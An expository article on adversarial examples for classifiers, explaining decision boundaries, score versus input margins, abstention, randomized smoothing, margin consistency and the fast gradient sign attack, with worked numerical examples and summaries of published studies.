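# How small input perturbations flip classifier labels: continuous scores, discrete decisions and the margin between them

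## How a classifier turns a continuous score into a label

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and an image classifier labels a photograph with a name such as "pig" or "ostrich". Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most compute one or more real numbers from the input and then turn those numbers into a label. The numbers change gradually as the input changes, but the label can only switch abruptly, because nothing lies between "spam" and "legitimate". Every *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, exploits this mismatch.

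### From input to score

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers called *features*. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values, often from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An email can become a list with one entry for each word in the classifier's vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. Below, x is the list and x_1, x_2, ..., x_d are its d entries.

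The *score*, or *logit*, is the real number that a classifier computes for a class before any label exists. With two classes a single score f(x) is enough, and its sign will give the label. The simplest scores are linear: multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results, and add a constant. Here is one for an image of only three pixels:

f(x) = 2x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − 1

For the input (0.50, 0.40, 0.42), the score is 1.00 − 0.40 + 0.42 − 1 = 0.02. A neural network computes its scores in more steps, using layers that multiply by weights, add, and then apply a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each of these steps is continuous, so the score is continuous too. This means that a small enough change in the input keeps the change in the score below any chosen positive limit.

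Programs often convert scores into probabilities. With two classes they use the *sigmoid* function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))),

which gives 0.5 at a score of zero and approaches 1 for large positive scores and 0 for large negative ones. With more classes the network computes a score z_k(x) for each class k, and the *softmax* function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.512, 0.463 and 0.025. Softmax never alters the order of the classes, and it depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes it is simply the sigmoid of z_1 − z_2.

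### The jump

The *decision rule* turns scores into a label. With two classes, the program checks whether f(x) is above zero (equivalently, whether p is above 0.5). With more than two, it picks the class with the largest score. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two labels tie. In the three-pixel example, the boundary is the plane 2x_1 − x_2 + x_3 = 1. In a neural network, it can curve in complicated ways. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, call the points on the boundary "flip points". At these points, two softmax outputs are equal and no other output is greater.

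Darkening the first and third pixels of the example by 0.01 each and brightening the second by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04, from 0.02 to −0.02. The probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.495, but the label flips because the score changes sign. In a spam filter, a change this small could determine whether a message reaches the inbox. The same drop from a starting score of 3.02 would lower the probability from 0.953 to 0.952 and leave the label unchanged.

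The discontinuity comes entirely from the decision rule. *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* (2020) writes an ideal classifier as a continuous "soft" classifier, with values between 0 and 1, followed by a threshold at 1/2.

### Measuring a small change

A *perturbation* is a change added to an input. Predicting its effect on a score requires the *gradient*, which lists the score's sensitivity to each feature. The sensitivity is how fast the score rises as that feature rises while the others stay fixed. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, (2, −1, 1) in the example, and is the same at every input. For a neural network, it varies from one input to the next. Multiplying each entry of the perturbation by the matching sensitivity and adding the products gives the predicted change in the score. This prediction is exact for linear scores and approximate for networks, where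 it is usually more accurate for smaller perturbations.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure, or *norm*. Three are in common use:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation above has an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of about 0.017 and an l1 norm of 0.03. Researchers who study adversarial examples choose one norm, set a limit on it, written as epsilon, and examine what an adversary can do within that limit. The choice of norm affects how the altered image looks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on learned classifiers, describes how attacks that keep the l2 or l-infinity norm small change every pixel a little and produce a faint blur, while attacks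 measured in l1 change a few pixels a lot and leave salt-and-pepper specks.

### Why the jump is unavoidable

Every useful classifier has inputs where a tiny change flips the label. If two inputs, A and B, have different labels, the midpoint of the straight line between them must have a different label from at least one of them, so at least one half of the line still has different labels at its two ends. Repeating this step on that half halves the distance each time. After twenty rounds, the two ends are about a million times closer together than A and B were, and their labels still differ. This holds for a neural network, a lookup table or a panel of experts, as long as it gives one repeatable answer at every point on the line and doesn't give the same answer everywhere.

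*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when inputs fill a box, with each feature ranging between two limits, a classifier is continuous only if it is constant, giving every input the same label. Labels have no values in between, so continuity would require every input to be surrounded by a small region with the same label. But the box is connected, so if a classifier uses more than one label, some input lies on a boundary between labels and has differently labeled inputs arbitrarily close to it. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, apply the same reasoning to image classifiers in particular.

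Image files do not quite meet this assumption. A pixel typically takes one of 256 levels, so the halving must eventually stop. But if we change A into B by adjusting one pixel by one level at a time, some single step must still change the label. Lowd and Meek used the same approach on emails in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Their procedure changes a legitimate email toward a chosen spam message one word at a time, first removing words that the spam message lacks and then adding words from it, and stops when the filter's label changes. The last two versions of the email differ by one word and get different labels.

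Keeping inputs away from the boundary avoids this problem. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984), which examines the general problem of making a discrete choice from a continuous quantity, explains why computers can nonetheless read their own memory reliably. A memory register holds each bit as a voltage in one of two well-separated ranges, for instance near 0 volts or near 5, and the machine never reads the register while a bit is changing. The boundary between the ranges does no harm because the voltage is never there during a read.

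The existence of a boundary matters less than where it runs relative to the inputs a classifier will meet, including those an adversary can produce. Turnbull and Čevora accept this, writing that instability is tolerable if only a small part of the input space lies near a boundary. Human vision has boundaries too, as photographs that mix small dogs with muffins show. Machine vision seems wrong in cases where an obvious pig lies so close to the boundary that adding a carefully made overlay at 0.005 strength changes its label to "airliner".

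They also argue that the troublesome part of the space shrinks towards zero as image resolution rises. This argument fails because their estimate bounds only the volume around one boundary point and its shifted, rotated and reflected copies, while a boundary is a whole surface of points. For example, suppose a classifier calls an image "bright" if its average pixel value exceeds 0.5. If every pixel is drawn at random between 0 and 1, about 27 percent of images lie within an l2 distance of 0.1 of that boundary, whether they have a thousand pixels or a million. Random pixels are also a poor stand-in for photographs.

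Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Along the straight line between two images, both images were usually far from the decision boundary, and the line crossed it only once if their classes differed. Of the lines joining pairs of correctly classified test ships, 89 percent never left the "ship" region. However, the direction of another photograph is seldom the shortest way to the boundary. When they searched for the nearest flip point instead, they found one at an l2 distance of 0.178 from one ship, while another image in the same network was 2.14 from its nearest flip point, more than ten times as far.

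### Abstaining and random labels

People often respond to the jump argument by suggesting a third output for uncertain cases, which some systems have. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the spam filter SpamBayes, which compares a message's score with two thresholds and returns "spam", "ham" (legitimate) or "unsure". *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) gives a general form of the rule, in which the classifier returns "don't know" if some measure of certainty falls below a threshold t.

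Letting the three-pixel classifier abstain replaces its one boundary with two. Suppose it returns "unsure" whenever its score lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Scores of 0.02 and −0.02 then give the same output, which removes the flip described earlier, but a move from 0.101 to 0.099 changes a label to "unsure", and the same thing happens at the other edge of the band. Lamport discusses the same proposal for a driver at a railway crossing who plans to stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. The driver still has to make an equally sharp decision about whether it is unclear.

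With the band, an adversary must change the score by at least 0.2 to turn one definite label into the opposite one, and a vanishingly small perturbation cannot do that to a continuous score. But the classifier also abstains on more ordinary inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if the original boundary stays fixed and the abstain region grows on both sides of it, the error on perturbed inputs falls and the error on clean inputs rises. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of error, which counts an abstention as a mistake on a clean input but not on a perturbed one. A useless classifier that abstains on every input would therefore have an adversarial error of zero.

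That way of counting also makes abstention look better than it is. If a self-driving car hands control to a human each time its classifier abstains, an adversary who can force abstentions at will can stop the car from driving itself. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore penalizes abstentions caused by an adversary, and the penalty depends on the size of the perturbation.

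A classifier can also abstain by returning a set of labels. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* shows that any robust approximation of a classifier with at least two labels must return several labels at some input, and that the tightest such approximation does so only on the boundaries. For example, if a classifier on a line switches label at 0, its tightest approximation returns both labels at exactly 0. Whoever has to deliver or block the email still needs a single label.

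Another suggestion is to draw the label at random, according to the probabilities. At a score of 0.02 the classifier would then choose the positive class in 50.5 percent of draws, and at −0.02 in 49.5 percent, so the share of positive labels over many draws changes as gradually as the probabilities do. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines such a classifier as robust if its output probabilities are locally *Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in the input can change them by at most a fixed amount per unit of input change (the *Lipschitz constant*). Image classifiers of this kind reached 82 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45 percent against perturbations with an l2 norm of 0.5.

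Each single decision is still discrete. A filter handles a given email once, and that one draw is either "spam" or "legitimate". Near the boundary, two draws on the same email disagree about half the time, so drawing the label at random hardly improves stability. An operator can get steady answers back by running the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and reporting the most common label, but this rule also has a boundary, where the top two labels tie. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers averaged in this way. With Gaussian noise, no perturbation below a certain l2 radius can change the reported label. The radius depends on the amount of noise and on the winning label's lead, and it shrinks to zero as the lead does.

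### From spam filters to AlexNet

Researchers first studied the problem in spam filtering, where spammers try to make the classifier fail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) analysed the naive Bayes filter. It adds up one number per word, positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail, and compares the total with a threshold. They called the distance between the total and the threshold the "gap", and treated the spammer's task as an optimisation problem of finding the lowest-cost set of changes to the message that closes the gap. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

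Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (also a weighted sum with a threshold, but trained differently) on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, with just under 290,000 features. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words with weights totalling −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test queries to the filter could do this with 30 words. Without feedback, an attacker could do it with 150 words or fewer, by choosing words common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words raised the score instead, because so much spam already contained them. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail, but its most negative weight was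 −0.63, so a single feature could move the median blocked message almost two thirds of the way to the threshold.

Both of these filters are linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded on only 0.025 percent of the examples. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the success rate was so low because the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. But an attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient shows which features to change and in which direction. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and their tests included images of handwritten digits.

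Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew wide attention to the problem with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though their aim was to understand what image networks had learned. As part of this work, they chose a wrong label for an image and looked for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that produced that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see altered backgrounds or reshaped objects. Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the chosen label a low probability. They adjusted the weighting until the label appeared.

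It worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. One was AlexNet, an object-recognition network whose success in 2012 did much to popularise deep learning. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though the altered copies are very hard to tell from the originals. The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the square root of the mean squared change in pixel value, was 0.006508, which is fewer than two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Much stronger random noise tends to cause far fewer errors.

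Szegedy and colleagues described the networks' input-output mappings as "fairly discontinuous". The phrase describes steepness, meaning that the scores change a great deal over some very short distances in the input. It isn't literally accurate, because a function is either continuous or it isn't. The scores are continuous, and the same paper derives a Lipschitz constant for the network's output, which would be impossible if they had jumps. The labels are discontinuous, as they are in any classifier that uses more than one.

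The paper also speculates that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet "dense", in the way that rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Because the scores are continuous, this is impossible. If the correct class leads by any positive amount at some input, it also leads at every input close enough to it, so each photograph where the correct class leads sits inside a small ball that contains no errors. The experiments show that for AlexNet, a change large enough to leave this ball can still be too small for a person to notice. The ball's size depends on how large the lead is and how steeply the scores change around the photograph.

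## Score margin and input margin: two different distances from a flip

There are two ways to measure how close an input is to getting a different label. The *score margin* measures it in units of score. If t is the class with the largest score at x, the score margin is

γ(x) = z_t(x) − (the largest of the other scores at x).

With two classes and a single score f(x), the *score margin* is |f(x)|. The *input margin* is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to x that alters the label. Textbooks on linear classifiers call the two quantities the functional margin and the geometric margin.

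Running the classifier once gives the score margin. Finding the exact input margin requires a search over every possible change to the input, which is generally intractable for deep networks, as Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore attack the network with a program such as DeepFool and record the smallest perturbation found that flips the label. This estimate can't be too small, but it can be too large because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation.

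Definitions of the score margin give different results when the classifier is wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, starts from the score of the correct class, so a misclassified image has a negative margin. The formula above starts from the score of the class that the network chose, so a wrong answer has a positive score margin, and its input margin is the smallest input change that flips it. On three standard image collections, Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie significantly closer to the boundary, on average, than correctly classified ones, so smaller changes tend to flip them.

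### The link for a linear score

A linear score has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by exactly w·δ. The input margin therefore depends on how large w·δ can get for a δ of a given size ε.

- If ε limits the l-infinity norm, each feature can move by at most ε, so the score moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the l1 norm of w.
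- If ε limits the l1 norm, the changes share a total budget of ε, and a unit of change moves the score by at most the largest absolute weight. That is the l-infinity norm of w.
- If ε limits the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the movement at ε times the l2 norm of w.

All three are cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖w‖_q is the *dual norm* of l_p, and for every l_p some perturbation reaches the cap exactly. To bring the score to zero, the perturbation has to move it by |f(x)|, so

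input margin in l_p = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the l2 version, the ordinary distance from a point to a plane, and uses Hölder's inequality to extend it to other norms. At exactly this distance the two labels have equal scores, so the program multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1.2 and x = (1, 1, 1). The score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the input margins are as follows.

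| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.3 / 3.5 = 0.086 |
| l2 | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.291 | 0.3 / 2.291 = 0.131 |
| l1 | 2 | 0.3 / 2 = 0.150 |

The last row is easy to check by hand, since lowering the first feature by 0.15 reduces the score by 0.30. The margins always come in this order because a perturbation's l-infinity norm never exceeds its l2 norm, and its l2 norm never exceeds its l1 norm.

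A margin in one norm can't be used in place of a margin in another. Suppose two classifiers, with weights (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), both give an input a score of 0.3. The second has a smaller l-infinity margin than the first (0.05 versus 0.1) but a larger l1 margin (0.15 versus 0.1), so which classifier is more fragile depends on the norm.

The formula also assumes that every feature can move in both directions. If the three features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the second is already at its maximum in this example, so it can't be raised to lower the score. Only the first and third can contribute, so the l-infinity margin grows to 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12. The l1 margin stays at 0.15, because the smallest l1 change that flips the label doesn't involve the second pixel. Some image studies impose this limit and others don't, so their reported distances can differ slightly.

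### Two ways to flip

An input margin is small if the score starts near the threshold or changes steeply with the input. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a result of the same form for nonlinear classifiers, in which a robustness radius depends on the ratio of the score margin to a local bound on steepness.

These two causes have very different effects on the classifier's confidence. With the weights above, an input that scores 0.0035 has an l-infinity margin of 0.001. A perturbation of twice the margin flips the label but only lowers the probability from 0.5009 to 0.4991, so confidence is low both before and after. If the score is instead 7 and the absolute weights sum to 7,000, the l-infinity margin is still 0.001, but a perturbation of twice the margin flips the label with high confidence before and after, lowering the probability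 from 0.999 to 0.001.

Only steepness can explain errors of this second kind, and attacks on image networks routinely produce them. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a size limit. When every pixel could move by up to 8/255, about 0.03, the network was more confident on a randomly chosen attacked image than on a randomly chosen clean one about 98 percent of the time. If the attack had only moved borderline images just across the decision boundary, the network would have had low confidence on them.

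Steepness also depends on direction. In a different set of networks, which reused layers trained on a larger image collection, Kalita and Singh brightened CIFAR-10 images by 10 percent, an average l2 change of 19.1, and flipped 2.8 percent of the labels. Mild JPEG compression changed the images by only 9.3 on average but flipped 21.7 percent. The input margin is measured in the worst direction, which neither operation is designed to find.

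### More than two classes

With many classes, the label changes as soon as any competitor catches up with the winner. For linear scores z_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, the winner t and a competitor k tie on a plane, and the two-class formula applied to the difference z_t − z_k gives the distance to that plane. The input margin is the smallest of these distances:

input margin in l_p = the minimum over k ≠ t of (z_t(x) − z_k(x)) / ‖w_t − w_k‖_q.

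Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the inputs that get label t as a region with flat walls, one for each competitor that borders it. The shortest way out goes through the nearest wall. For a network, the difference between the gradients of the two scores at x replaces w_t − w_k, and the result is an approximation. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call the numerator the "distance" the scores have to cover and the denominator the "speed" at which they cover it.

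A competitor that is far behind but closing fast can therefore beat the runner-up. Here is a case with two features and three classes, at the input x = (1, 1):

z_A = 3x_1 − 1
z_B = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2 − 1.7
z_C = −x_1 + 3x_2 − 1

| Competitor of A | Score | Gap to A | Weight difference from A | Its l2 norm | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.2 |

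Class A has the highest score, 2.0, and B is second at 1.8, well ahead of C. The score margin is the 0.2 gap between A and B. But the scores of A and B respond almost identically to the features, so closing that gap takes a large change in the input. C's score responds very differently, and moving the input to (0.84, 1.12), an l2 distance of 0.2, brings A and C level at 1.52 while B is at 1.38. C is therefore closer than B in input space, even though B sets the score margin.

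The same thing happens in large networks. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) tested a 50-layer scene classifier with DeepFool, which moves an input toward the boundary that the gradients predict is nearest. The new label was the class with the second-highest score in 65.79 percent of cases, so about a third of the images ended up in some other class. DeepFool does not always find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so this is only a rough estimate of how often the second-ranked class is nearest.

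An attack can fail if it chooses its target classes by score alone. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for measuring robustness, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, even on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Melamed and colleagues instead took the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, sorted them by the ratio of gap to gradient difference, and attacked the nine with the smallest ratios. Their method succeeded on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded and on several more, and it ran five times faster. In two of their examples, the target classes that produced a flip ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

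Even when computed exactly, the input margin gives only the distance to the nearest boundary point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the closest boundary point to each, then for the closest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and in an ordinarily trained network the perturbations became noticeable only somewhere beyond the fiftieth direction. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, pushed the boundary farther away and in most cases also increased the number of different classes found near an image. So two images with equal input margins can differ a good deal in how many ways a small perturbation can flip their labels.

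### Confidence is not distance

Multiplying the weights and the constant in the three-feature example by 10 raises the score from 0.3 to 3 and the probability from 0.574 to 0.953. The l-infinity margin is now 3 / 35, which is still 0.086. With three classes, multiplying the scores 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 by 10 raises the winner's softmax probability from 0.457 to 0.881. The decision boundaries again stay in place, because scores that tied before still tie.

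Engineers make this kind of adjustment when they use *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one constant, chosen so that its probabilities match how often it is right. The rescaled network might assign a probability of 80 percent where it used to assign 99 percent, but every image keeps its label and its input margin. If the 80 percent is well calibrated, about four in five such answers are correct, but it doesn't measure how small a change to the input would flip any one of them.

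*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) observes that softmax probabilities saturate far from the boundary. In a two-class case, score gaps of 10 and 20 both give a probability that rounds to 1.000, so the rounded probabilities don't distinguish them. The paper then treats an input's distance from the boundary as proportional to its largest score. This cannot hold in general, because adding 5 to every score raises the largest one without moving any boundary. The gap between the top two scores is unaffected by such a shift, but it still changes when the scores are rescaled, so a score margin of 3 may correspond to very different distances in two networks.

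Comparing score margins within a single network is more promising, since all its inputs share the same scale. For a two-class linear score, the score margin and the input margin rank inputs in the same order, because the input margin is the score margin divided by a constant. With three classes, the rankings can differ. The classifier above gives the input (0.725, 0.8) scores of 1.175, 0.875 and 0.675. Its score margin is 0.3, larger than the 0.2 at (1, 1), but class C is now only 0.5 behind the top score, so the l2 input margin is 0.1, half its value at (1, 1).

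### What a flip implies about the scores

Kalita and Singh prove that, for any classifier that picks the label with the largest score, a change in the scores can flip the label only if the score margin is at most √2 times the l2 norm of that change.

The proof is short. Write Δ_k for the change in class k's score, and suppose that class k catches up with or overtakes the winner t. Before the change, t led k by at least γ. Closing that lead requires

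Δ_k − Δ_t ≥ γ.

The left side is at most |Δ_k| + |Δ_t|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side exceeds the left by (a − b)². So |Δ_k| + |Δ_t| is at most √2 times √(Δ_k² + Δ_t²), and counting the changes in the remaining classes can only make that square root larger. Hence

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂.

The constant √2 can't be any smaller. If the winner leads by 0.2, then drops by 0.1 while the runner-up gains 0.1, the two tie. The change has an l2 norm of 0.1√2 (about 0.1414), and √2 times that is exactly 0.2. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for the largest change in any single score. If no score moves by more than e, the margin shrinks by at most 2e.

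Neither proof depends on how the input changed, so the results apply equally to an adversary's perturbation, a rotation or JPEG compression. A large change in the scores does not always cause a flip. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves the label the same. The results concern distances between scores, so they give no information about the size of the input change unless a Lipschitz constant links the two. In the three-class example, a score change of 0.14 could in principle flip the label to B, but the smallest input change that causes a flip leads to C and changes the scores by 0.82.

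### What flips add to confidence

A common way to check a prediction is to alter the input slightly and see whether the label changes. The flip implication suggests that this may add little. Whether the label flips depends on how far the scores move and on the score margin, which the first run of the classifier already provides. If the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images move by similar amounts, watching for flips measures the same margin with more computation.

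Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness and contrast (applied separately), faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. For each image, they combined the share of changes that did not alter the label with a measure of how steady the confidence was. They measured how well this consistency score identifies the network's mistakes using the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

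On clean images, softmax confidence did better than the consistency score in every family of models. For convolutional networks with reused layers, confidence reached 0.876, while the consistency score reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The share of surviving labels on its own reached 0.700, but only 0.508 among predictions with at least 90 percent confidence, where a second check would be most useful.

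The most direct test compared images with similar score margins. Within such groups, how far the scores moved predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The images whose labels flipped mostly had small margins.

There were two exceptions, both in cases where the confidence itself was already corrupted. On images with added noise, the consistency score beat the score margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful check, presumably because it removes some of the noise, so a label that depends on the noise tends to change. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence kept almost none of this advantage unless its training data included labelled examples of similar noise, which an operator will rarely have.

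The other exception was adversarial attack. When each pixel could move by 2/255, the consistency score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack had raised it. The attacker knew nothing about the check, however, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. At a limit of 4/255, an attacker who also tried to keep the label steady under the six changes reduced the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6 percent of these attacks changed the network's prediction, compared with 98 percent without the extra requirement. Kalita and Singh tried only one such strategy, and a better one might avoid much of that drop.

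The flip implication also gives a rule for deciding which images need no check. The rule measures how far the six changes move the scores on a set of unlabelled images, sets a threshold near the top of that range, and clears any new image whose score margin exceeds it. With a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, it cleared 23 percent of images on average, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3 percent of images were both cleared and flipped. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it cleared only 1.2 percent. The guarantee covers these six changes on images like those in the measured set, so it does not cover deliberately designed perturbations.

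### Margin consistency

Against designed perturbations, the score margin can be useful if it at least ranks a network's inputs in the order of their input margins. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model *margin-consistent* if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller score margin.

They prove that an operator can flag fragile inputs from the scores alone if and only if the model has this property. If a model is margin-consistent, then for any perturbation size ε there is a score threshold λ such that the inputs with score margins up to λ are precisely those with input margins up to ε. For a finite set of inputs, λ can be the largest score margin among the inputs with input margins up to ε. Conversely, suppose the more fragile of two inputs has the larger score margin. If ε is the smaller of their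 input margins, any λ high enough to flag the fragile input also flags the sturdier one, so no threshold works.

Real networks can't be expected to be exactly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 adversarially trained networks come, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used attacks to estimate l-infinity input margins for 10,000 test images per network, then compared the two orderings with the Kendall rank correlation. This is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a value of 0.80 means that nine pairs in ten are in the same order. They report correlations of up to 0.86, though the highest entry in their table is 0.85. Thirty of the networks scored 0.68 or more.

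For these thirty networks, the score margin identified vulnerable images well. A threshold set to catch 95 percent of the images that a perturbation of 8/255 could flip also flagged between 12 and 33 percent of the safe images. The margin can also save work. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to choose a threshold, and could then estimate fairly accurately how a network would fare on all 10,000.

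The link was weak in two CIFAR-10 networks, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same alarm flagged about 83 percent of their safe images. The network with 0.43 was among the most robust in the study, so poor robustness doesn't explain the weak link. Both networks were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Such a method might move the boundary away from an image without raising the image's score margin by a corresponding amount, but two networks are too few to establish that. A small extra network, trained to predict input margins from the values that feed the final layer, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, so those values still held some information about the input margins.

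Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the link between score margin and input margin holds when the layers before the final one roughly preserve distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. The final layer is linear, so the many-class formula applies to it exactly, and the remaining error arises because some pairs of classes have larger weight differences than others. Correcting for this hardly changed the correlations. They also warn that very long training could weaken the link, because it tends to pull all images of a class towards a single point in the final layers, whether they started near the boundary or far from it.

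Their results cover only adversarially trained networks on untampered images. In an ordinary network, nearly every image is close to the boundary, so there are few safe images to distinguish from vulnerable ones. The adversarial examples in the study had very small score margins, but the attack that produced them searches for the nearest boundary point and is not designed to go past it. Kalita and Singh's attacks on ordinary networks continued past the boundary and ended with high confidence in the wrong label, so an alarm based on the score margin would have passed those images as safe.

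Later work has applied the idea more than it has tested it. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to microscope slides of lung tumours and reported Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These correlations are between the score margin and the distance to the boundary in the network's final layer. Both quantities come from the same score gaps, so the correlation could be high even if the network's score margins were unrelated to distances in its input.

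## The worst small change to a linear classifier

An adversary who knows the input margin still has to find the change that flips the label. For a linear score, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic underlies the *gradient-sign step*, one of the simplest attacks on neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as the "fast gradient sign method", or FGSM.

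"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" limits the l-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any pixel, because digital images have limited precision. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel's change is too small for the file format to store, a sensible classifier should keep the same label, at least when the classes are well separated.

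### Choosing each feature separately

Suppose a linear score f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the adversary wants to make it negative. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

w·δ = w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + ... + w_dδ_d.

The l-infinity limit requires only that each δ_i lie between −ε and ε. Moving one feature doesn't restrict the others, so the adversary can minimise each term of the sum separately. If w_i is positive, the lowest value of w_iδ_i comes from δ_i = −ε, and if w_i is negative, it comes from δ_i = ε. Either way, the term contributes −ε|w_i|. A feature with zero weight has no effect and can stay where it is. Together these choices make up the perturbation

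δ = −ε sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. It lowers the score by ε(|w_1| + ... + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖_1. No permitted perturbation lowers the score further, because none can lower any single term further. To raise a negative score, the adversary reverses every sign. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the perturbation as sign(w), without the ε, but the score change they give for it includes the factor.)

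The three-feature example has weights (2, −1, 0.5), a constant of −1.2 and the input (1, 1, 1), which scores 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The new input (0.9, 1.1, 0.9) scores 1.8 − 1.1 + 0.45 − 1.2 = −0.05. The label flips because ε is larger than the l-infinity margin of 0.086.

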